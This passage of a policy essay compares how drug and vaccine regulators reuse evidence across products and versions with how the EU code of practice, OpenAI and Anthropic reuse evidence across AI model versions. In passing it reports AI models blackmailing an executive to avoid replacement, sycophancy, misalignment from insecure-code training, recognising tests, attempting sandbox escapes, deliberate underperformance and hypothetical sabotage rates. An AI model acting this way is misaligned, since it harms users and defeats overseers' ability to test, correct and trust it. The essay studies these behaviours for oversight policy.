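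In July 2023, FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients on GLP-1 drugs. Its first look at the trials found no link, but each trial had too few cases for a precise estimate. FDA then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, 60,338 of them on a GLP-1 drug, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. On 13 January 2026, it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour (FDA, 2026).

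FDA also used insurance records to follow 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes treatment. After FDA adjusted for differences between the groups, intentional self-harm was no more common on GLP-1 drugs, including among patients who also had obesity. This study complements the trials, which randomisation protects from bias, by covering ordinary patients and the more serious outcome.

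FDA's announcement gives no risk ratio or interval, so readers can't see how large an increase the agency ruled out. For a rough estimate, suppose 0.1% of patients on placebo had an event, as in the antiepileptic trials for conditions other than epilepsy and psychiatric disorders. If GLP-1 drugs had no effect, trials with this many patients would typically rule out an increase of more than about 46%. That is a much tighter limit than Klein and colleagues could set with 5,996 patients, and it is tight enough to justify removing a warning that had come from other drugs.

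### Exempting a product and ending a warning

These decisions suggest four questions for anyone drawing the boundary of a class.

1. Is there a mechanism that could plausibly cause the harm, and does the untested product share it? For JAK inhibitors, the answer was a fairly clear yes. Nobody had identified one for antiepileptics, and the older weight-loss drugs had little in common with GLP-1 drugs except their purpose.
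2. Do the products' results vary more than chance allows, and could the test have detected a worrying amount of variation? If it couldn't, "no significant difference" is a poor reason for treating the products alike.
3. What evidence would exempt a product?
4. What evidence would end the warning for everyone?

Regulators often leave the last two questions unanswered, partly because the standard would be very hard to meet. If an antiepileptic were harmless and events occurred in 0.24% of placebo patients, its maker would need a trial with about 19,000 patients on the drug and 19,000 on placebo to have an 80% chance of ruling out the class's odds ratio of 1.80. Felbamate's trials had 340 patients in total, so they would probably have recorded no events on the drug even at the class's average risk. The absence of events in so few patients shouldn't exempt a drug from the warning.

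Ending a warning can be easier, because researchers can pool all the products' trials. The regulator could state in advance the largest increase in risk it would tolerate, and remove the warning once the upper bound of the pooled interval falls below that limit. Without such a limit, a warning may stay on the label because nobody is responsible for reviewing it.

### Should bad news spread more easily than good news?

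A hierarchical model treats both kinds of news the same way, so any asymmetry must come from the consequences of being wrong or from how people respond.

The case for giving evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety is strongest when the harm is severe and the warning has few downsides. A randomised trial that finds a harm in one product shows that the harm is possible, but a few hundred patients without an event are weak evidence of safety. Leaving untested products out of a warning can also make them look safer than the tested ones, which worried FDA's advisers in 2008. Manufacturers have strong reason to look for evidence of safety, so the regulator needs to do less to support claims of safety than warnings of harm.

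But warnings can do harm. According to Jefferson's *Suicide-Risk Warning on Anti-Seizure Medications Lacks Evidence*, Michael Sperling, one of Klein's co-authors, argues that uncontrolled seizures are more dangerous than the suicidality FDA warned about, and that the consequences may be worse if patients become afraid to take their medicine. Warnings also accumulate when one bad result adds a warning to every product and no good result can ever remove it. Manufacturers then gain little by testing their own product, and doctors can't tell which product in the class is safest.

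A simple calculation can show when a warning is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the product shares the harm, B the harm that a warning would prevent if it does, and C the harm the warning causes by putting people off. The warning does more good than harm if

q × B > C, so q > C/B.

Antiepileptics were associated with 1.9 extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 patients. If closer monitoring would prevent a quarter of these, B is about 0.48 per 1,000. If the warning leads 2 patients in 1,000 to stop a drug they need, and one in 20 of those comes to comparable harm, C is 0.1 per 1,000 and the warning is justified when q is above about 21%. If it leads 10 in 1,000 to stop, C is 0.5 per 1,000 and the warning does more harm than good even if the risk is certain. The fractions are invented, but they show that 8 more patients per 1,000 stopping a drug they need can determine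 whether a warning is justified.

The asymmetry is therefore reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as extra monitoring, new tests or a statement that the risk is unknown. A regulator should want stronger evidence before restricting one product's use because of what another did. Once a product's own data rule out a meaningful increase in risk, the class's bad record should no longer count against that product.

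### What is a class of AI models?

A class of AI models could be a lineage, all models trained by a certain method, or all products of a certain type. The right choice depends on what causes each harm.

Some harmful behaviour appears in several model lineages. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In an adapted version, OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

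These models came from competing companies, so a fault in one lineage can't explain the result, though similar training methods or something about the scenario might. The blackmail rates vary far more than chance allows, even between models from the same developer. A hierarchical model fitted to them would therefore provide almost no information about the rate for a seventeenth model. The finding justifies testing every new agent for blackmail, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a new agent will do it. Newer versions have also replaced the models in that test.

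The ability to recognise tests also appears in more than one lineage, since recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have it. Evaluators should suspect it in any new frontier model but measure its effect separately for each version.

Training method is the closest equivalent to a drug's mechanism. Any developer that rewards replies users like has a reason to look for the sycophancy seen in GPT-4o, and any developer whose training data may contain bad advice has a reason to test for broader misalignment. For hidden traits that pass between models through training data, the class is narrower, mainly models with the same base. Outsiders often can't tell which models belong to a class because developers rarely publish enough about their training.

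Defining the class by product type makes more sense when the harm depends on who uses a model and how. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk category, but they did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. Claude was the most likely to answer directly and Gemini the least likely. The consequences of this shared weakness for a user in crisis would depend on the product.

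These studies measure chatbots' replies, not what happens to users afterwards. Incident reports can't establish whether chatbots cause harm either, because people who are already lonely or suicidal may be more likely to confide in one. Researchers faced the same problem with antidepressants, and randomised trials largely resolved it. For chatbots, they could randomly assign users to different safeguards, or follow comparable users of different products, as the FDA did with the two diabetes treatments.

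US authorities have mostly defined the class by product type. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation, whichever model they run on, and excludes those used only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also give what is in effect a class warning, by telling users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

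That warning imposes little burden, and it can be defended on incomplete evidence for the same reason as the statement on deucravacitinib's label. A ban on minors using any chatbot would need better evidence, because some minors may get help from a chatbot that they wouldn't seek elsewhere.

Exemptions should be easier to get for AI models than for drugs, at least for behaviour that testers can provoke. If a new model blackmails no one in 300 independent runs of the blackmail scenario, the rule of three puts its blackmail rate in that scenario below 1%. The runs take hours and don't require 38,000 patients, although they prove little if the model recognises the scenario as a test. No quick test exists for harm that builds up over months of conversation, so developers would have to follow real users.

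AI warnings also need an end date. FDA took two and a half years to investigate GLP-1 drugs and ask for the warning to be removed, and the drugs stayed the same throughout. An AI model with a new version every two months would go through 15 versions in that time. A class warning for AI models should list the versions that produced the evidence and lapse after a set period, perhaps a year, unless the harm still appears in tests on current versions.

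## Approving an update on its predecessor's evidence: influenza and COVID-19 vaccines

Influenza vaccines, like AI models, change too often to run a full trial of every version. The virus's surface proteins keep mutating, so antibodies against last year's strain may not stop this year's. Manufacturers have about six months to make the new vaccine, including more than 150 million doses for the United States. Regulators approve each new version mostly on the evidence for earlier ones.

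### The yearly strain change

Each February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter. FDA then normally consults its vaccine advisers and chooses the strains for the US. *An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States* (Weir and Gruber, 2016) describes the next steps. Manufacturers grow a seed virus from the chosen strain, and FDA checks that it still resembles that strain, because growing a virus in eggs can alter it. FDA also tests the potency of three to five batches of each strain. The manufacturer then blends the strains and sends samples from every lot to FDA.

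Legally, the update is a supplement to an existing licence. How much new evidence FDA wants depends on what has changed:

| Change | Evidence FDA has required |
|---|---|
| New strain of the same subtype, in a killed-virus or recombinant vaccine | Manufacturing and quality data, but no new clinical data |
| New strain in a live vaccine | A study of about 300 adults |
| A fourth strain added to a three-strain vaccine | Trials of safety and antibody response |
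| A new subtype, such as H5N1 bird influenza | Trials of dose, safety and antibody response |
| A new production method, such as growing the virus in cells | A trial of whether the vaccine prevents influenza |

Live vaccines need the extra study to show FDA that the new strain is weak enough, because the virus multiplies in the recipient. New subtypes need trials partly because the usual dose may not work. According to FDA's *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (H5) Virus Vaccines* (2024), the H5N1 vaccine that FDA approved in 2007 required two doses of 90 micrograms. A standard seasonal vaccine contains 15 micrograms of each strain.

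The FDA treated the 2009 pandemic vaccine as a strain change because seasonal vaccines already contained an H1N1 virus. Manufacturers therefore didn't have to finish trials before approval, but most doses still arrived after infections had peaked.

Urgency also affects how much evidence regulators require. For H5 vaccines, FDA proposed in 2024 that companies updating the strain between pandemics should supply human antibody and safety data. During a declared pandemic, it could approve the same change first and ask for those data later. *The Road to Readiness* describes how European regulators accepted an H5 update on manufacturing data alone. The biological uncertainty is the same in both situations, but delay does more harm during a pandemic.

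An efficacy trial of a seasonal vaccine would take a winter, and its results would arrive when the next strain was due. Regulators also have decades of experience with these updates. EMA's *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Note for guidance* (2014) argues that yearly changes in the virus are unlikely to alter a vaccine's safety radically, and that the production process changes only slightly. In hierarchical-model terms, regulators have seen enough versions to judge how much common reactions vary between them.

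An approved vaccine can still protect poorly. Weir and Gruber put effectiveness at about 60% when the vaccine matches the circulating viruses. In 2025–26 the match was poor, and vaccination reduced adults' outpatient visits for influenza by only 22% to 34%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA vaccine advisers recommend adding subclade K to fall shots*. FDA changed all three strains for 2026–27. CDC's *2026-2027 Flu Season* explains the choice of one new strain, a variant that had spread widely.

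### What immunobridging assumes

When regulators want human evidence but can't wait for people to fall ill, they often accept antibody levels instead. *Immunobridging* infers a vaccine's protection from the antibody response it produces, compared with that of an established vaccine. Let f(t) be the share of vaccinated people who reach antibody level t, and r(t) the chance that a person at that level is protected. Then

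protection = Σ r(t) × f(t)

The new trial measures only f(t), and the analyst takes r(t) from the established vaccine. A few hundred participants may be enough, because antibody levels can be measured in all of them, while few would catch influenza in any one winter.

Suppose a high antibody level protects 80% of people and a low level protects 40%. If the new vaccine gives 70% of people a high level and the rest a low one, the predicted protection is 68%. But if the same levels protect only 50% and 20% of people against the new strain, the true figure is 41%, even though the antibody trial would produce the same results.

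The relationship between antibody levels and protection is not well known even for influenza. Europe long used a threshold of 1:40, meaning that a blood sample still blocked the virus after 40-fold dilution. That figure came from experiments that deliberately infected healthy adults with weakened viruses. *A review of the changes to the licensing of influenza vaccines* (Wijnans and Voordouw, 2015) cites a study in which children needed 1:110 for 50% protection and 1:330 for 80%. It also reports that laboratories' results have differed by up to 80-fold, so the same laboratory needs to test both vaccines. FDA's *Clinical Data Needed to Support the Licensure of Seasonal Inactivated Influenza Vaccines* (2007) acknowledges that studies designed to measure how well influenza vaccines work had not identified a specific antibody level associated with protection.

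Regulators use the method anyway, with non-inferiority margins for the antibody response. EMA's draft *Guideline on influenza vaccines* (2014) acknowledges that this assumes similar antibody responses will give broadly comparable protection.

Immunobridging also provides evidence only of a vaccine's benefit. High antibody levels are no evidence that a vaccine won't cause seizures. For safety, regulators rely on small trials, an unchanged production process and monitoring after release.

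### COVID-19 vaccines and the dispute over them

In 2022, FDA considered using the influenza procedure as a model for COVID-19 vaccines. It had said that the first updated vaccines would need clinical trial data, but then chose a formulation that was very unlikely to have such data before the autumn campaign, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID Vaccine Strain Changes Could Be Made By US FDA*.

The companies had already tested *bivalent* boosters, which combined the original strain with the omicron variant BA.1. In Moderna's trial, antibody levels against BA.1 were 1.75 times as high with this booster as with the original vaccine. By summer, BA.4 and BA.5 had replaced BA.1. On 31 August, FDA authorised boosters that targeted the original strain and BA.4/BA.5. The agency based this decision on human data from the BA.1 boosters and tests of the new boosters in mice.

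Two small human studies published in January 2023 found no clear antibody advantage for the updated booster over the original, but the companies' own trials found one. The BA.1 data had been a reasonable guide to short-term safety, but a less certain guide to how much the new component would help.

FDA then moved to single-strain vaccines: XBB.1.5 in 2023, JN.1 or its descendant KP.2 in 2024, and mostly LP.8.1 in 2025. It approved each update mainly on manufacturing data and laboratory or animal tests, without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevented illness.

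In May 2025, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, who then led FDA's vaccine centre and FDA itself, set out a stricter policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Antibody data would still be enough for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at high risk. For healthy people under 65, FDA would expect randomised trials that measured illness. Prasad and Makary argued that the benefit of repeated boosters was uncertain in people who had already had several doses or infections. The vaccines also carry a known risk of heart inflammation, estimated on FDA's labels at about 27 cases per million doses of the 2023–24 vaccines in males aged 12 to 24.

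Critics objected that healthy people who wanted a vaccine would lose access to it, and that trials could not keep up with changes in the virus. The required trial size supports the second objection. Suppose 2% of unvaccinated participants catch COVID-19 during a trial, and the vaccine halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of showing that the vaccine prevents at least 30% of cases, the minimum FDA set for the first COVID-19 vaccines, the trial would need about 21,000 people. By the time the trial finished, the vaccine would probably have been updated to a different strain.

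That is a good argument against a trial for every update, but the procedure could still be tested occasionally. One large trial every few years would show whether antibody responses still predict protection in healthy adults. It would be easier to justify ethically in countries that don't offer the vaccine to this group.

In August 2026, FDA approved XFG-variant vaccines from Pfizer and BioNTech, Moderna, and Novavax's partners, as Contagion Live's *FAQ* (2026) reports. The approvals are still restricted to people aged 65 and over and younger people at high risk, according to Mid-Day's *US FDA approves new Covid-19 vaccines ahead of 2026-27 season* (2026).

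The dispute also extends to influenza vaccines. In a November 2025 memo, Prasad said that FDA would revise its approach to yearly influenza vaccines, partly because he considered the antibody tests a poor substitute for evidence of protection. Twelve former FDA commissioners warned that his plans would make it harder to keep vaccines up to date. FDA's agenda for 2026 then listed new guidance on the clinical data needed for influenza vaccines. In its *VRBPAC Written Comments 3.11.2026* (2026), the Alliance for Aging Research complained that the guidance's title didn't make clear whether it would cover new vaccines, yearly updates or both, and warned that introducing new requirements that spring could disrupt production.

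The process for choosing flu strains has also changed recently. In 2025, FDA chose them in a closed meeting with other agencies, without convening its advisers (BioSpace's *FDA Makes Flu Vaccine Recommendations Without Convening Advisors*). It consulted its advisers again in March 2026.

Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, mFlusiva, needed an efficacy trial even under the older rules because its production method was new. FDA at first declined to review the vaccine, and the disagreement was over the trial's comparison. Moderna had tested mFlusiva against a standard-dose vaccine, although US guidelines prefer stronger ones for people aged 65 and over. The trial found 26.6% fewer cases with mFlusiva than with the standard vaccine. FDA's advisers unanimously supported the vaccine in June (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*), and FDA approved it in August.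 The approval for people aged 65 and over depends on further data (Shroff, 2026, *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*).

### Fluvax and febrile convulsions

In April 2010, doctors in Western Australia noticed young children having *febrile convulsions*, seizures brought on by fever, after influenza vaccination. On 23 April, Australia suspended seasonal influenza vaccination for children aged five and under. *The manufacturing process should remain the focus for severe febrile reactions* (Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy, 2015) reports a rate of 5 to 7 convulsions per 1,000 doses. In all 66 cases with a recorded brand, the child had received Fluvax or Fluvax Junior, made by the Australian company CSL.

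Comparing brands soon narrowed the search to CSL's vaccines. In Western Australia, 62 convulsions followed 14,096 doses of CSL's vaccines, and none followed 4,720 doses of a rival vaccine, Influvac. At CSL's rate, about 21 would have been expected after that many doses of Influvac.

Australia's regulator found nothing wrong with the vaccine's potency and no bacterial toxins or live virus in it. A factory inspection found only minor inconsistencies. Approval of a strain change depends on checks like these.

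CSL's researchers blamed two new strains combined with fragments of viral RNA and fat left over from production. Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy put more weight on the production process, because CSL's vaccines had caused unusual amounts of fever before they contained those strains. In two earlier trials, up to 39.5% and 28.6% of children under three had a fever, compared with about 6% to 8% for other brands. There was also one convulsion in each trial, among 197 and 710 children respectively. Two cases in 907 children give a confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 8 per 1,000, so the trials could not rule out the rate seen in 2010.

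The two explanations are compatible, because an unchanged process can suit one year's strain better than the next. CSL used a chemical to break up the virus, and later found that tripling the chemical's concentration for one type of strain removed much more of the leftover material.

From 2011, Australia no longer approved Fluvax for children under five, and US advisers recommended against CSL's vaccine for the same age group. Both countries advised using other brands for slightly older children where possible.

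### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

GlaxoSmithKline prepared for a pandemic by submitting a *mock-up file*. European regulators assessed a vaccine containing an H5N1 strain, on the understanding that the company would replace that strain with the pandemic strain once it appeared. The EU approved the H1N1 version, Pandemrix, in September 2009. It contained AS03, an *adjuvant* (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response).

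In December 2009, a Finnish doctor suspected that Pandemrix had caused one child's narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. The concern became public in August 2010, long after the vaccination campaigns had ended, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. By then, more than 30 million Europeans had received the vaccine. EMA had asked countries to watch for a list of possible side effects that didn't include narcolepsy (*AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*).

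*Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* reports that new narcolepsy cases among Finnish children under 17 rose from 0.31 per 100,000 a year to 5.3 in 2010. A Finnish study of vaccination and health records estimated that the vaccine multiplied the risk by 12.7 at ages 4 to 19 (95% interval 6.1 to 30.8). *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* found a 14-fold increase in risk among people under 19, and 1.9 extra cases per 100,000 doses. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines*, an overview of reviews, gives a higher figure for children and adolescents, about one case per 18,400 doses.

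No feasible trial before approval would have found this. By the rule of three, even at a rate of 1 in 18,400, a trial would have needed about 55,000 vaccinated children for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Researchers would also have had to follow them for months and recognise a disorder that nobody expected.

The cause is still uncertain. The overview found no increased risk with Arepanrix, another H1N1 vaccine with the same adjuvant, so the adjuvant alone doesn't explain the cases. An assessor with a full list of ingredients in 2009 would not have known which combination to worry about.

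In July 2011, the EMA advised using Pandemrix in people under 20 only if the seasonal vaccine was unavailable. The UK had used it again the previous winter, when seasonal vaccine ran short.

### Europe's attempts at a better check

For decades, European regulators required a small trial of every updated seasonal vaccine. Each trial enrolled 100 adults, half of them aged 60 or over, and no children, so it could not have detected either harm. Even with 100 young children, there would have been only a 36% chance of at least one convulsion at the rate seen in Western Australia.

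EMA dropped these trials from the 2015–16 season because they revealed too little about safety or efficacy. Its *Interim guidance on enhanced safety surveillance for seasonal influenza vaccines* (2014) instead asked companies to monitor at least 100 vaccinated people in each age group and report within a month of first use. This was meant to detect a marked increase in common reactions. More fever, for example, could be an early sign of convulsions. EMA did not expect such small groups to reveal rare harms.

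Each season's vaccine was usually compared with the same product from the previous season, which could hide a long-standing problem. Suppose 29% of toddlers had a fever after one year's vaccine and 37% after the next. With 100 children in each group, comparing the two years would detect the increase only about 23% of the time. Comparing the new vaccine with a competing one that caused fever in 14% would detect the difference about 97% of the time. AI developers should likewise compare a new version with other companies' models as well as with its predecessor.

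Wijnans and Voordouw doubted from the start that data from 500 people could predict rare harms, and recommended linking vaccination registers to health records instead. EMA reached a similar view after ten years. Its *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Interim guidance* (2025) reports that the scheme could not detect changes in the frequency of reactions, because nobody could establish how many people had received the vaccine. Most reports described common, expected reactions, and the findings came too late to influence the next season's production. EMA now relies on its routine monitoring, which it expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic.

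### When the shortcut is defensible

The seasonal procedure is defensible because the production process stays fixed, the manufacturer makes only one known kind of change, antibody levels can be measured as a proxy for benefit, and surveillance can detect rare harms. Most AI updates only partly meet these conditions.

AI developers rarely keep the process fixed, and often change training data, reward signals and methods in the same release, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Rerunning an unchanged training recipe on newer data would be closer to a strain change. But Fluvax shows that a familiar process can work badly on new material.

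The effects of a known change are also harder to contain in an AI model than in a vaccine. FDA can confirm that a seed virus matches the chosen strain, and the rest of the vaccine should be the same as before. An AI developer can list exactly which training examples it added, but it can't tell from that list what the model learned from them.

AI developers need a stand-in measure for rare harm. They have little need of one for benefit, because they can directly measure how well a model does most tasks. Fever partly served this purpose for febrile convulsions, which occur only with fever, because fever is common enough to measure in 100 children. Attempts to reach outside a sandbox might play a similar role for AI agents. Recent Claude models made such attempts far more often than they misused what they found, so attempts are easier to measure. A sharp rise in attempts would be a reason to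 delay a release, but no one has yet shown how closely attempts predict serious harm.

AI developers could do better than vaccine regulators at surveillance. They can count how often each version is used and, if they keep the records, search old conversations for a harm that nobody thought to list. But a harm like narcolepsy, which appears months later and outside the product, would leave little trace in those conversations. If eight months passed between the first suspicion of a harm and its public disclosure, as happened with Pandemrix, an AI developer could release several more versions with the same fault in that time.

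An update to a separate safety filter is the AI update most like a strain change. Suppose a developer retrains the filter every month on new *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, using the same method each time and without changing the model. Testers can measure how many new jailbreaks the filter catches, whether it still catches old ones and how many harmless requests it blocks. If the filter can only block replies, the new version can do harm in two ways, by letting through something the old one stopped or by refusing someone who needed help. The developer could reasonably deploy it based on these tests and its predecessor's record, with close monitoring. As with influenza vaccines, a good match to recent threats doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

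Further training of the model itself is more like moving to a new influenza subtype. The previous version's safety record can help testers decide what to look for, but the new version needs its own safety tests before release. A newly pretrained base model is like a new vaccine production method, and its developer should assess it as a new product.

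## How AI rules and developers rely on earlier models' evidence

Unlike vaccine manufacturers, AI developers generally don't need a regulator's approval for each update. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models assess the risks themselves and report to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models. If a new model closely resembles one that has already been through this process, the EU's code of practice allows a lighter procedure.

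Independent experts drafted the code, which appeared on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

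The Safety and Security chapter deals with *systemic risks*, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory must reduce them before going ahead.

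### Reference models and the three tests

Appendix 2 of the chapter describes the lighter procedure, which starts from a *safe reference model*. This earlier model has to meet three conditions:

1. It has completed the full assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has the report. Models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 don't need this.
2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
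3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models is hard to defend on safety grounds. It covers Claude Opus 4, for example, even though the model frequently resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. The developer decides whether such a result disqualifies a model as a reference for loss of control. The exception matters less each year because new frontier models are far more capable than those from mid-2025. However, a developer could still use it for a small, cheap model.

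The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

1. *Risk scenarios.* The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. *Benchmarks.* The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
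3. *Known differences.* The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer makes this judgement separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a version with new tools needs its own comparison even if its weights are unchanged.

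The code requires the developer to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for the benchmarks, the known differences between the models and its knowledge of the reference model. The margin allows for measurement error and missing information, but the code doesn't specify how wide it must be.

The code also doesn't say whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can become the reference for the next one. If it can, developers could form chains of comparisons like the one behind the ASR hip, and the "minor increases" that each comparison disregards could add up over several versions. The wording suggests that it can't, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the code treats a similarly safe model as having skipped parts of it. The AI Office should confirm this reading.

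### What the developer can skip

If the new model qualifies on a risk, the developer doesn't have to arrange testing for that risk by independent outside evaluators before release. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access afterwards, including access to a version with few safeguards. It can leave out the public summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report updates it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

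The developer still has to run its own evaluations, monitor the model, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report that explains how both models meet the criteria in Appendix 2.

Most of these exemptions therefore reduce outside scrutiny. Outsiders may also not know when a developer has used one, because the developer explains its reliance on a reference model in the report that it no longer has to summarise in public.

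The case for the exemptions is that safety work should be proportionate to risk. Under the code's opening principles, developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Outside evaluators are also scarce, and some get only days to test a major new model. If a developer releases a smaller, weaker version of a model that evaluators have just examined, three weeks of their time would probably be better spent on a more capable model.

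The argument against the exemption is that the developer decides whether its own model qualifies, and if it decides yes, it excludes the outsiders most likely to notice a mistake. Outsiders might also find something new in a version that looks unremarkable to its developer. The exemption seems reasonable when the model is weaker and the risk depends mainly on capability, but it is much harder to justify for loss of control.

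### A standard without an error rate

Appendix 2 requires a judgement of similarity but doesn't specify how many questions a benchmark needs, how large a difference matters or how often a more dangerous model may pass by luck, so reasonable developers could apply the benchmark test in very different ways.

Suppose the reference model's true score on a benchmark of hacking skill is 40%, and each model answers a separate set of 200 questions. The table gives the chance that a new version passes under three readings of the test:

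| Reading of the test | Equally capable version passes | Version with a true score of 45% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Its measured score must not be higher | 52% | 17% |
| Its measured score must not be significantly higher | 98% | 83% |
| The 95% interval for the increase must lie below 5 points | 17% | 2.5% |

"Within a negligible margin of error" could mean the test in the middle row, which most of the more capable versions pass. "Sufficiently wide safety margin" points to the bottom row, the non-inferiority test described earlier. That reading is the safest of the three, but with 200 questions it also rejects most versions that are no more capable than the reference. With 2,000 questions for each model, an equally capable version would pass about 90% of the time, and the more capable one would still pass only 2.5% of the time.

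The number of benchmarks also matters because the new model must pass all of them. Under the top row's reading, an equally capable version has a 52% chance of passing one benchmark but only about a 4% chance of passing five. Testing more thoroughly therefore makes a developer less likely to qualify, and developers have a large say in which benchmarks count as relevant. The AI Office could avoid much of this problem by asking for the benchmarks, the number of questions and the pass mark in advance.

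### What a low capability score leaves out

A low benchmark score is good evidence against some risks. A model that can't find security holes even with help from skilled testers is unlikely to help an attacker much. The code requires developers to try hard to bring out a model's full abilities in these benchmarks and to guard against models that deliberately underperform.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better tools and prompts can reveal more, but the benchmark test needs an upper bound. Comparing two models partly solves this if testers underestimate both by the same amount. However, they may underestimate the newer model by more if it is better at recognising a test or gains more from good tools.

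Capability scores provide much less evidence about *propensities*, the things a model tends to do. Suppose the reference model attempts sabotage at 1 in 1,000 opportunities and succeeds in 40% of its attempts, so it causes harm at 4 in 10,000 opportunities. If a new version is less capable and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts, but makes them at 1 in 100 opportunities, it causes harm at 30 in 10,000, more than seven times as often.

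The benchmark test would not detect this because it counts lower scores as safer. That makes sense for hacking skill, but on a test of honesty a lower score is usually worse. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned, and there is also no reason to expect that training to raise its capability scores.

The known-differences test mentions propensities, but it covers only differences the developer knows about. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so it could honestly have reported no known difference. For loss of control and manipulation, the code should require developers to run the same behavioural tests on both models, and it should limit how much worse the new model's results may be.

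### When developers reassess a model

The code separately requires developers of models already on the market to update their reports if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their argument for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Possible grounds include further training, new tools, new kinds of use, better evaluation methods, and serious incidents involving the model or a similar one. If the developer's own change is the reason for the update, the developer must finish a full assessment before releasing that change.

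This rule depends on the developer recognising that a change is material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so the rule might not have led to a full assessment.

OpenAI's framework adopts the "materially undermined" trigger and the exemption for similarly safe models, but its rule for skipping six-monthly updates mentions only capabilities. Under the code, a developer may skip an update if "the model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" (affordances include the tools and access a model has). OpenAI may skip it if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update". A model that had become more deceptive but no more capable would therefore not need an update under OpenAI's rule. The framework is a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may follow the code more closely.

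Under its framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. These tests could catch an unexpected change in behaviour, but they are optional. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out, which was more cautious than its evidence required.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. To avoid repetition, it expects to analyse similar models "collectively rather than individually", with a justification for each grouping.

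This trigger also depends on capability, so a new model with the same abilities as its predecessor but worse behaviour could go up to six months without a Risk Report. For models used only inside the company, the trigger is the level of risk from misalignment or automated research, which is a better criterion because it can include behaviour. Anthropic could reasonably apply this criterion to public releases too.

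Outsiders may rarely check how Anthropic groups its models. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires a full external review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and has important information removed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

Anthropic's system cards fill part of the gap between Risk Reports. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic disclosed a higher alignment risk than for earlier Sonnet models. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish findings on severe risks with each frontier release.

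Recent releases show three ways in which developers use evidence from another model:

- Anthropic inferred Fable 5's alignment from that of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. This is the most direct reliance of the three.
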